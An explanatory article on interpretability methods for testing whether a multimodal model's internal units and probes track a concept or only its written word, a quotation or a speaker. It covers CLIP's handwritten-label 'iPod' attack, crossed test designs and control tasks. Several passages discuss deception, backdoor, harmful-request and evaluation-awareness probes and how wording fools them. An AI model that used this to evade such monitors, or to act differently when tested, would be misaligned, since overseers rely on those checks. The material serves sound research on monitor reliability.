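# How to tell whether a multimodal model's internal representation tracks a concept or the words, quotations and speakers that go with it

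## What a model might be representing: a concept, its word, a quotation or a speaker

Interpretability researchers explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. They often look for some part of those numbers that rises whenever a certain thing appears in the input, then name that part after the thing, such as a spider neuron, an anger direction or a deception feature. The name can easily be wrong, because in ordinary pictures, texts and recordings a thing appears alongside its written name, people talking about it and people known for it. A part of the network that tracks any one of these will seem to track the thing itself.

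In early 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a pair of networks that scores how well a picture matches a line of text. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) showed that writing in a picture can change how CLIP classifies it. CLIP classified a photograph of a Granny Smith apple correctly, but classified the apple as an iPod after someone taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to it. OpenAI noted that this method needs "no more technology than pen and paper". CLIP gave the wrong answer "with near certainty", according to Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, and Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than it had been in the right one.

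Suppose someone finds a unit inside CLIP that is strongly active for this photograph and for product shots of iPods, and labels it "iPod". The unit might represent the four letters on the piece of paper, or the concept of a pocket music player, triggered by the letters. It might also mistakenly represent that such a player is in front of the camera, or correctly represent that somebody has written the word there.

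The wrong answer alone does not settle this. Shah pointed out that CLIP had to complete a caption with a single class name from a fixed list, and he cautioned against saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. He later relayed demonstrations in which better-worded captions significantly reduced the effect. So the activations probably carry information about both the fruit and the note, and the available captions affect which one determines the answer. Learning more requires examining the model's internals.

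### The parts of a model and the tools for examining it

Most of the models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens: pieces of words for text, square patches for pictures, short stretches for sound. It gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe each layer as adding to a running total. At every position,

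new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

The attention heads move information between positions, which is how the vector at the word "bank" comes to reflect a river elsewhere in the sentence. The MLP, a small network of artificial neurons, works on one position at a time. An activation is whatever numbers the model computes at one layer and position for a given input. (OpenAI's neuron study used a version of CLIP whose image network is of an older, convolutional kind, but it too has layers, neurons and activations.)

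A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers frequently look for a direction instead, a vector v in the space of activations. A common method is to take the average activation over inputs that contain the concept and subtract the average over inputs that don't. The score of a new activation h is then its projection onto the direction, h·v. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, and a linear probe is another way to find a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a few active units out of many, and each unit is called a sparse feature.

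CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors, and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. In the transformer versions, the image encoder has one extra position, the class token, whose final vector summarises the whole picture. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class ("an image of an apple", "an image of an iPod") and picks the caption whose vector is nearest to the photograph's. Saying that CLIP "calls" the apple an iPod therefore means only that the photograph's vector is nearer to the iPod caption's than to the apple caption's.

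A multimodal language model produces sentences. It usually has a separate encoder for images, often one of CLIP's type, and another for sound if it takes sound. A small network converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors, and the converted vectors enter the same sequence as the words. The model can confuse a thing with its written name in the encoder, before the language model processes the input, or later.

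Researchers interfere with activations in three main ways. Ablation removes part of an activation h, for instance its component along a direction v, which leaves h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v. Patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, giving h + αv, and the researcher observes how the output changes.

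### Five explanations of one activation

The table lists what the "iPod" unit might be tracking and, for each possibility, inputs that should activate it. The associated person is Steve Jobs, who presented Apple's first iPod.

| What the unit tracks | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word form | the letters i-p-o-d, even inside "tripod" | the same letters on a box that holds a camera tripod | the sounds of "iPod", even at the start of "I podcast on Fridays" |
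| The concept, called up by the word | "iPod" on a shopping list | a card with "iPod" on it and nothing else | a voice saying "iPod", in any accent |
| The concept as present or asserted | "There is a pocket music player on the desk" | the player on a desk, no writing in view | the clicks of its scroll wheel, or a speaker reporting that she has one in her hand |
| The concept as quoted or mentioned | He said, "That's my iPod"; "iPod" has four letters | the apple with its note, or a speech bubble in a comic strip | a newsreader repeating a customer's complaint about an iPod |
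| A person associated with it | a paragraph about Jobs's childhood | a portrait of Jobs | Jobs's voice, on any subject |

A word and the concept it names can vary separately because names and things do not match one to one. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), which studies text-only models, distinguishes names shared by several entities from entities that have several names. A unit for the concept should stay active when the name changes and become inactive when the same name means something else.

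Even careful writers blur the distinction between a concept and its word. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. As an illustration, they imagine a neuron that is active whenever the word "blue" occurs, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards blue-related concepts when someone increases its activation. They conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. But this neuron would stay near zero for "azure", "the colour of a clear sky" and every other wording, which is at least as consistent with it representing the word "blue". Its effect on the output shows that the word leads to the concept at some later point in the model.

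The line between asserted and quoted rests on the philosophical distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "iPods are small" uses the word to talk about music players, while "'iPod' has four letters" mentions it. In quoted speech, the words have their usual meaning, but someone other than the author is responsible for them. Knowing that a concept is active in a model doesn't tell us which of these cases applies. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He argues that the system might hold even a complete proposition as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

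Sensitivity to wording is not always a defect, because a model sometimes needs it to get the meaning right. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) uses the sentences "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos", which are true or false together. But when each follows "She believes that", one report can be true while the other is false, because she may not know what the official language is.

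A concept like anger is much harder to separate from the person expressing it than the iPod is from Steve Jobs. A shouting voice is an instance of anger and also a fact about a depicted speaker, meaning a person shown, heard or described in the input. The words may not match the voice, as when someone says "I'm fine" through clenched teeth. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) compares how much audio models rely on the words with how much they rely on the sound of the voice.

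### Why a response to the written word proves little

A unit that responds to a bare word may still represent a concept, because reading a word can call up its meaning. OpenAI compared CLIP's "Spider-Man" neuron with the "Halle Berry" neuron that neuroscientists found in the human brain, which responds to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name, but not to other names. The response to her name is evidence that the neuron represents a concept. The "Spider-Man" neuron responds to spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero, so its response to the word should be considered in the same way.

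CLIP seems to have both routes. Its image encoder places printed words roughly near the things they mean. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) used the image encoder alone to match photographs of scenes with pictures of words, such as a playground with the printed word "playground". It found the right word for 15.58% of the photographs in a collection with 365 kinds of scene, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. With both encoders and plain class names, CLIP scored 37.25% on the same photographs.

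The same researchers also made pictures of random letter strings and had CLIP match each picture with the right string out of 20,000. CLIP matched 61.77% correctly, compared with 76.38% for real words. Random strings have no meaning, so CLIP must have matched them by their letters. A unit in such an encoder may respond to a written word through its meaning or its letters, and the response alone would look the same. A response to "tripod", which contains the letters "ipod", or no response to an unlabelled iPod would be better evidence of which it is responding to.

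### Why ordinary data ties the explanations together

Materzyńska and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from the training data, where text on products, signs and labels often appears right beside the thing it names. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat such text. They ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. About 55% of the images contained writing, and in about three-fifths of those the caption repeated at least one word of it. Across the whole collection, about 15% of caption words appeared letter for letter in the image, or 30% counting near matches.

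On a pair like that, a network can match image to caption by recognising the object, by matching letters, or both, and the training objective rewards all of these. There is also a feedback loop, because OpenAI's CLIP, which is known to give too much weight to writing in images, helped select the data for later models. LAION-2B includes only pairs that CLIP scored at 0.28 or higher.

The researcher's own examples can have the same problem. Suppose that an activation gains a vector a when the thing is in the picture and a vector b when its name is. If the two always occur together in the examples, the difference between the average activations with and without them gives the direction v = a + b. If a and b are equally long and at right angles, a labelled iPod scores (a + b)·(a + b) = 2‖a‖² above the baseline. The label alone and the iPod alone each score ‖a‖² above it, so this direction cannot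 distinguish them, and more examples of the same kind will not help.

### Decodable, general, used

People who say that a model "represents" a concept may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the concept can be decoded, meaning that a probe recovers information about it from the activations better than chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score highly by memorising word identities, so information about the words may be enough to support this claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) observes more broadly that work on probing doesn't always distinguish the world from the data. In the apple photograph, the iPod would be part of the world, while the letters are part of the data.

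A stronger claim is that the representation generalises across forms. The same direction or probe should work, without refitting, on photographs, on descriptions that avoid the name and on speech, and it should not activate for "tripod". An even stronger claim is that the model uses the representation, so that changing it changes the output in the way we would expect for that concept.

Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model uses the information being probed. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count simple black shapes. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but the model's answer stayed the same when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from an image with a different count. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count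 poorly from such patches, but replacing the activation of a single patch could flip the answer from 1 to 2. The study used one small model and artificial pictures, and Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary, but it is enough to show that accurate probing doesn't establish use and poor probing doesn't rule it out.

Showing that a model uses a representation doesn't prove that the representation tracks a concept. If the "iPod" unit responds only to letters, ablating it might still make the model label the apple correctly, since the letters caused the wrong answer. To claim that a model uses the concept, one needs to show both generality and use for the same representation.

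### What depends on the answer

Some developers and researchers want to use probes on models' activations to detect signs of harm or deception. A probe that has learned vocabulary instead of the concept will raise false alarms. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used only text prompts to test probes for harmful requests. Harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", set off false alarms 40 to 80% of the time. Pictures and sound can cause the same error in more ways, such as through a photographed placard, a film still with subtitles, or a news clip in which a presenter reads out a threat.

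*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which used text-only models, is more encouraging. It trained deception probes on identical statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and concluded that the probes detect intent more than particular content. Because the statements are identical, a probe can't use their wording to distinguish the two cases, but it could use the wording of the instruction, since only one version contains the word "deceptive". The case for intent therefore depends on how the probes do on separate test sets without that prompt.

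A monitor can often work without proof that the model uses the representation being probed. Barez and colleagues make this point about probes that detected hidden backdoor behaviour in a text-only model almost perfectly, arguing that a safety filter has to flag the danger but need not explain the mechanism. It is harder for a monitor to do without a probe that generalises, because the people and models it watches will not keep to the words in the probe's training set.

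## Building test material in which the concept and its words vary separately

A fairly small set of inputs can separate a concept from its name if it includes the combinations that are rare in ordinary data. For the iPod, these are pictures of the player with no writing visible and pictures of the word "iPod" with no player. The set also needs pictures with both and pictures with neither. Experimenters call this a crossed design because it combines each setting of one factor (whether the object is present) with each setting of the other (whether its name is present).

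### The arithmetic of four cells

Each row below gives a different unit's average activation over many inputs of each type. The numbers are invented.

| Behaviour of the unit | Both | Concept only | Word only | Neither | Concept effect | Word effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the concept | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mostly follows the word | 5.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 0 |
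| Needs both | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 4.7 |
| Needs either one | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 2.35 | 2.35 | −4.7 |

The concept effect is the average rise in activation when the thing is added. In the top row, adding it raises the activation from 1.1 to 5.0 if the word is there and from 0.3 to 4.2 if it isn't. Both rises are 3.9. Adding the word raises the activation from 4.2 to 5.0 if the thing is there and from 0.3 to 1.1 if it isn't, so the word effect is 0.8. In the second row, the middle two numbers are swapped, which makes the concept effect 0.8 and the word effect 3.9. Someone who collects only labelled players and unrelated pictures would measure only 5.0 and 0.3, a difference of 4.7, for all four units.

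An interaction means that the effect of the concept depends on whether the word is there:

interaction = (both − word only) − (concept only − neither).

A unit that activates only when both cues are present might represent labelled products, while one that reaches its maximum activation with either cue alone might represent the concept however it is evoked. Both units show the same average effect for each cue, so the averages mean little without the interaction between the cues.

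A small interaction may come only from the way networks compute. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial language. In some versions of the language, a word and its grammatical class made separate contributions that added together. Networks that set negative values to zero, as many do, still showed an interaction distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, and purely linear networks cannot produce one.

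Houghton and colleagues also split up the activations of six text-only language models for words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb:

average for a word in a class = overall average + word part + class part + interaction.

The interaction made up 10 to 25% of the total, while the noun–verb difference shared by all the words made up 4 to 8%. Even with the shared difference removed, a probe could tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses at least 90% of the time in the two largest models. Grammatical class is not a concept like anger, but if models encode concepts in the same way, a single direction averaged over many words will miss what is particular to each word.

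### Two tests that filled in the missing cells

Adding descriptions to category names, as in "California Gull, which has gray back and wings", had slightly improved CLIP's classification accuracy, which suggested that CLIP recognises the features described. In *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer fitted the names, and then tried the right descriptions without names. They found that CLIP relied almost entirely on the names. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy was 75.0% with the name and the right description, 70.1% with the name and a random description, and 22.1% with the right description alone. On a collection of bird photographs, the figures were 63.5%, 62.1% and 5.3%.

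It doesn't follow that CLIP can't see grey wings. Some of the descriptions, such as "a nocturnal bird", name nothing that a photograph could show, so they would fail with any model. Zang and colleagues went on to select general, visible features without category names, and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's scores for 400 of them. It identified 83.4% of the birds. (The classifier had training examples, so this figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones.)

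A second case comes from a text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers had trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary user requests, and had taken the probes' accuracy as a sign that language models notice when they are being tested. But test questions usually look like exams, with lettered options, and user requests don't. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested all four combinations of purpose (test or user request) and format (exam or casual). A probe trained only on exam-format tests and casual user requests labelled 94.5% of exam-format user requests as tests and missed every casually worded test. After training on all four combinations, the probe mislabelled only 7.2% of exam-format user requests and recognised every casually worded test.

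That recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the casually worded "tests" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, while the casual requests came from people's shared chatbot conversations. A probe could separate the two by learning the style of each collection. Devbunova calls the dialogue lines an approximation. A better version would use the same sentences in all four cells.

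### Adding quotation and speaker

Two more factors complete the set of rivals: whether the words are the author's own or quoted, and whether the person involved is the one associated with the concept. With two settings each, four factors make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells. Text can fill them from one template:

- both: "Maria's desk holds one iPod and no stapler"
- concept only: "Maria's desk holds one pocket music player and no stapler"
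- word only: "Maria's desk holds one stapler and no iPod"
- neither: "Maria's desk holds one stapler and no pocket music player"

Turning each sentence into a quotation from Maria ("My desk holds one iPod and no stapler," said Maria) adds four versions, and replacing Maria with Steve Jobs adds another eight, making 16 cells. Each of the four effects is the difference between the average of eight cells and the average of the other eight. Twenty items per cell makes 320 items, and every comparison uses all of them.

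Here "absent" means that the sentence denies the thing is there. Even the "neither" sentence brings a music player to mind, so the template tests whether a unit tracks whether the thing is present. To test whether a unit responds when the concept is merely brought to mind, the "neither" sentence must be one that doesn't refer to a music player, such as a sentence about a stapler and a lamp.

Some cells in the design are hard to fill, and others are impossible. Inside a quotation, the concept can be "present" only according to the speaker, who may be lying. A picture without writing can't contain a written quotation, so the cell for an iPod that is quoted but not named needs a speech bubble with other words in it. Every recording of speech has a voice, so a researcher can change the speaker but can't remove the speaker entirely. Sentences that Jobs never recorded would need a synthetic voice,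 and the other voices should then be synthetic too, or the unit may just be responding to synthetic speech.

It is often better to leave such a cell empty than to fill it with something bizarre, because the oddity might itself change the activation. But estimating the missing value then requires assuming that there is no interaction, which can't be checked without the fourth cell. In the top row of the table, for example, the estimate for "both" under this assumption is 4.2 + 1.1 − 0.3 = 5.0.

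### Kinds of test item

In each row of the table, a researcher claims that a unit tracks the presence of a thing, except in the last row, where the claim is about anger in the voice.

| Item | Example | Rival explanation | The rival is in trouble if the unit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description without the name | "the gadget that held all her songs" | the word form | active |
| Synonym or translation | "Spinne", German for spider | one particular spelling or sound | active |
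| Homograph (one spelling, two meanings) | a bat in a cave, a bat at a cricket match | the spelling | active for the animal only |
| Nonsense string | a note reading "dpio" on the apple | writing of any kind | inactive |
| Negation | "one stapler and no iPod" | the concept as merely called up | inactive |
| Mention-only sentence | "'iPod' has four letters" | the word, however someone uses it | inactive |
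| Picture with a mismatched caption | an apple captioned "iPod", an iPod captioned "apple" | the caption | active for the second only |
| Speech bubble credited to different people | the same bubble with its tail moved | the character who speaks | equally active for both |
| Same sentence in different voices | "It's eleven o'clock", said calmly and angrily | the words | active for the angry voice only |

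Descriptions take the most work to write. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short stories, written for text-only models, that each convey one of eight emotions without naming it. The stories also avoid synonyms, related forms such as "furiously", and phrases such as "lost his temper". In one story meant to convey rage, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund in six withdrawals. The matching neutral story has the same people, papers and phone and is almost the same length, but the fund has grown by four percent.

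A story about rage is also about something else, such as money. Keeman therefore sets all eight emotions in each of six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal and medical failure, so that a unit that responds to stolen money isn't mistaken for one that responds to rage. Keeman's earlier *Whether, Not Which* (2026) states the prediction for a smaller set. If a model encodes the topic, it should represent stories of grief over a death more like other stories about death than like stories of grief over a career. Another 48 texts are vivid but unemotional, such as one about a lathe cutting brass, and test whether a probe is only responding to rich description.

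Translation pairs work best when the two words look different. English "animal" and Spanish "animal" can't separate the concept from the word because they are spelled the same. Models may also split long words into several tokens and keep short ones whole, so a probe could use the number of tokens as a cue. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of eight European languages in text models, kept only translation pairs in which each word was a single token.

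A homograph must have exactly the same form in both meanings. Houghton and colleagues counted "walk" and "walking" as separate words because their input vectors could differ before the context had any influence. Another method is to give a familiar word a new meaning inside the prompt, as *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) did with text-only models. Its comparison prompts replace the word with a bland one such as "thing" or "item". The bland words also needed screening, since even "object" fits some contexts better than others. In its behavioural tests, the study averaged over six bland words for each test item.

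Negations and mention-only sentences contain cues that a unit could respond to instead of the concept. If "no" occurs only where the thing is absent, a unit that responds to "no" will look like one that tracks absence. To prevent this, every sentence about Maria's desk contains "no". Likewise, if some sentences put quotation marks around "iPod", others should put them around a different word.

Mismatched captions should run in both directions, as in the table, and the writing should have the same size and position in every picture. Benchmarks that add misleading writing to photographs provide many such pictures. Comics can supply speech bubbles. *Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a vision model to record who speaks in 10,282 balloons from American comics. But writers give characters lines that suit them, and villains make most of the threats, so a researcher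 still has to move the bubble's tail or redraw the character without changing the words.

Some of the spoken material already exists. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* uses collections of recordings in which actors read bland sentences in various emotional tones. Given only the transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "neutral" 96.6% of the time, so the words carried almost no sign of the emotion. Given only the recordings, it named the right emotion 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Where words and tone agreed, it scored 38.8% from the transcripts and 37.6% from the recordings, so that material can't be used to determine whether a model listens. These figures measure the model's answers rather than its activations, but the same recordings could test a probe. Each actor should perform every emotion, or the probe may learn to recognise the actor instead.

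Even in plain text, the speaker can affect the result. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) describes every emotion in the third person because earlier work found that first-person writing and role-play can shift the direction a researcher extracts.

### Checking the material itself

Before examining the model's activations, it's worth trying to predict the labels from the words alone. A bag-of-words classifier uses the words in an input but not their order. It can't determine whether the iPod is on Maria's desk, because "one iPod and no stapler" and "one stapler and no iPod" contain the same words. For pictures, text-recognition software can supply the words, and for recordings, a transcript can. If the classifier succeeds, the labels are still correlated with the words in the test material.

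In published test sets for text-only models, the wording often reveals the label. Wang and colleagues found that simple classifiers based on words and short phrases distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with 84 to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%, compared with over 98% for probes on activations. Wording can also reveal the label in sentence pairs with matching structure. For *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs on a shared template, one sentence expressing ambition and the other not. A probe on the average of Llama-3-8B's input vectors, which the model looks up for each token before any layer combines them, separated the sentences with 87% accuracy. A probe on the last token in the final layer reached 92%.

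Even when paired sentences differ by only a word or two, the words alone can be enough to tell them apart. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to study an older model, GPT-2 XL. A baseline using averaged word vectors scored above 0.9 out of 1 on 26 of the sets, and the paper excluded those sets from most of its analysis. Researchers who need to keep such sets could report the baseline's score beside the probe's, or look separately at the items the baseline gets wrong.

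Keeman's stories only partly pass this check, because a ready-made list of positive and negative words still separates the emotional stories from the neutral ones. The strongly charged words it picks up include "died" and "wrong", but none of them names an emotion. A probe that succeeds on these stories therefore can't be relying on words for emotions, but it could be detecting words for bad events. A classifier trained on the stories' own vocabulary would be a harder test than a ready-made list.

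Length and style need matching too. Devbunova's test questions had a median of 248 characters, and the user requests only 113. She sorted the questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of requests from each. To test phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o change the content of harmful prompts but keep their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had been nearly perfect on the originals had learned the form of the request, and they correctly labelled only 8 to 37% of the altered prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the altered prompts, accuracy rose to 83–100% on the two collections tested.

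A random split into training and test items won't reveal this, because the same phrasings end up on both sides. Whole words and whole templates should stay out of training, and matched partners should stay on the same side of the split. The probes that scored above 98% in Wang and colleagues' own splits recognised at most 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a collection they hadn't trained on, and in one case none. (Control tasks, which give words random labels, test the probe instead of the material.)

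People should check that each item fits its label. Zang and colleagues had three annotators judge each sampled description, and the annotators found that about a third of the descriptions in one earlier set were tied to a category. Abdelwahab and colleagues checked their labelling model against at least 360 hand-labelled examples per concept, though the labellers were students and found some cases quite subjective. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all the stories alone and considers it a priority to have several clinicians write a version. An emotion classifier scored the stories as more emotional than their neutral partners but identified the intended emotion only 5.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% on texts with emotion words. Either the classifier depends on those words or the stories don't convey the intended emotion clearly, and ratings from independent readers would help to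 determine which.

Human checks matter most when a language model has written the items, but they may not catch everything. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote test prompts as everyday requests, and people audited all 371 rewrites to check that the meaning was preserved. However, each rewrite had been chosen from seven candidates because a probe rated it least like a test. This suits the study's aim of making benchmarks more realistic, but the chosen rewrites can't serve as an independent test of the same probe.

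A model used to generate test items can also leave traces in the text that distort the results. When Devbunova used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite user requests as exam questions, it sometimes filled in an answer. Her probe classified 55 to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests before she removed these answers and 94 to 95% afterwards, so the answers had been hiding much of the effect. Abdelwahab and colleagues used one prompt to produce sentences with the concept and another to produce sentences without it, and they acknowledge that subtle patterns may still reveal the labels. It is safer to run the items for every cell, even items that need no change, through the same model with the same instructions, and to keep some human-written items for the final test.

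## Checking whether a probe has learned the concept or the vocabulary

Even in well-matched test items, some wording usually correlates with the label, and a probe will learn to use that wording if it improves accuracy. Several checks estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from wording. Researchers developed them almost entirely on text-only models, but the checks need only activations and labels, so they also work for models that take images or speech.

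### How wording gets into a direction

Subtracting the average activation without the concept, μ₋, from the average with it, μ₊, gives the direction

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

A new activation h counts as containing the concept if its score h·v is above a threshold, usually halfway between the scores of the two averages.

Suppose that each activation is the sum of a concept part c, which only the positive examples have, and a part e_x for the word x at that position. Then

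v = c + Σₓ [P(x | concept) − P(x | no concept)] e_x.

Words that are equally common in both sets cancel out, and every other word leaves some of its vector in the direction v. If "furious" fills 10% of the positions in the angry set and never occurs in the calm set, v contains a tenth of the vector for "furious".

Logistic regression learns a weight vector w and a constant b, and estimates

p(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

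Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The vector w then serves as the direction.

Unlike subtraction, logistic regression gives more weight to cues that vary little within each set. With plenty of data, almost no penalty on large weights and the same bell-shaped noise in both sets, it weights each independent cue by the difference between the two sets' averages divided by the cue's variance. Suppose the concept and its word each raise the activation by 1 along their own axis, but the noise has a standard deviation of 2 on the concept's axis and 0.5 on the word's. Subtraction weights them equally. Logistic regression gives the concept a weight of 1/4 and the word 1/0.25 = 4, so the word counts sixteen times as much. In many datasets a written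 word probably varies less than the concept, because the word is spelled the same way every time while a concept such as anger takes many forms.

A linear probe can also memorise an arbitrary list of words. If the vectors for n words are linearly independent, which requires n to be no larger than the number of dimensions, some weight vector w will give every word the score that matches its label. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe trained on them could in principle memorise labels for thousands of words.

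### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how easily a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a text-only language model from 2018, and with probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical classes. A probe could do well by learning that "walk" goes with "verb" (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025), without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

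The control task has the same inputs and the same set of labels, but each word in the vocabulary gets one label at random, in the proportions in which the real labels occur. Every occurrence of the word then has that label, whatever the context, so "walk" might be an adjective throughout. Hewitt and Liang train a second probe of the same kind on these labels. It can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They define

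selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Shrinking its hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

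Suppose a probe must tell whether "bat", "mouse", "crane" and "seal" refer to animals. Each word occurs 25 times in training and 25 times in the test. "Bat" and "seal" mean the animal 20 times out of 25, and "mouse" and "crane" only 5 times. The control task labels "bat" and "mouse" A, and "crane" and "seal" B. The table shows the best accuracy a probe could reach, depending on what information the activations carry. It also includes a control that shuffles the real labels among the occurrences of each word, so 20 of the 25 occurrences of "bat" are still labelled as animals, but those 20 are chosen at random.

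| The activations carry | Real labels | One random label per word | Selectivity | Real labels shuffled within each word | Real minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word only | 80% | 100% | −20 | 80% | 0 |
| the meaning only | 100% | 50% | 50 | 68% | 32 |
| both | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80% | 20 |

In the bottom row the selectivity is zero, although the probe for the real task must be reading the meaning, since the word alone would get it to only 80%. So selectivity measures how easily a probe of this kind could have memorised the words, which is different from whether this probe did. The shuffled labels are a better guide here, because a probe can beat them only with information that differs between occurrences of the same word. (With so few words, the random draw matters too. If "bat" and "seal" had shared a label, the selectivity in the middle row would have been 20, so a researcher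 should repeat the draw several times.)

Both controls can also test for explanations other than vocabulary. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on text-only models to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of reasoning would recover the answer. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone testing an anger probe on speech could similarly assign each speaker a random label, or shuffle the labels within each speaker's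 recordings.

Two papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are trivial and unlike real language, because a word like "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its own prompt-based method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by that gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

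An alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. The message is longer if the probe has memorised a list than if it has learned a simple rule. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that this method, unlike selectivity, doesn't require tuning the probe's size.

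### Comparing with the model's input vectors

A probe trained on a language model's input vectors (its embedding layer) can use only the vocabulary. If it does nearly as well as a probe trained on a later layer, the second probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the later layer represents anything beyond words.

This baseline is fair only if it includes all the words that the later layer could draw on. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a probe for ambition on the input vector of the last token alone, and it scored close to 50%, as one would expect from a single token. Their final-layer probe was only 5 points better than their probe on the average of all the input vectors, so attention heads could have produced most of the rise from 50% just by carrying word information to the last position. The final-layer probe's lead over the last-token baseline is therefore weak evidence that the model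 works out who is ambitious.

The same study also trained probes on randomised labels and on activations from random input tokens, then tested them on the original examples. A sharp drop in accuracy was meant to show that the real probe relies on something meaningful, but a probe that had learned only vocabulary would show the same drop, because both kinds of randomisation break the link between words and labels. A more useful check compressed the activations until the probe had fewer than 80 parameters, and accuracy was still good. A probe that small can't hold a long arbitrary word list, although it could still have learned a general leaning towards words about success.

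Hewitt and Liang tried a harder baseline by passing ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, which randomly mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Linear probes scored 96.3% on this network's output and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer, with selectivities of 20.6 and 31.4. The accuracies alone would suggest that training added almost nothing, but word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, which suggests that probes there got their accuracy from something else. ELMo's first layer had the highest accuracy, 97.2%, but a selectivity of 26.0, so ranking layers by accuracy can favour layers where words are easier to memorise.

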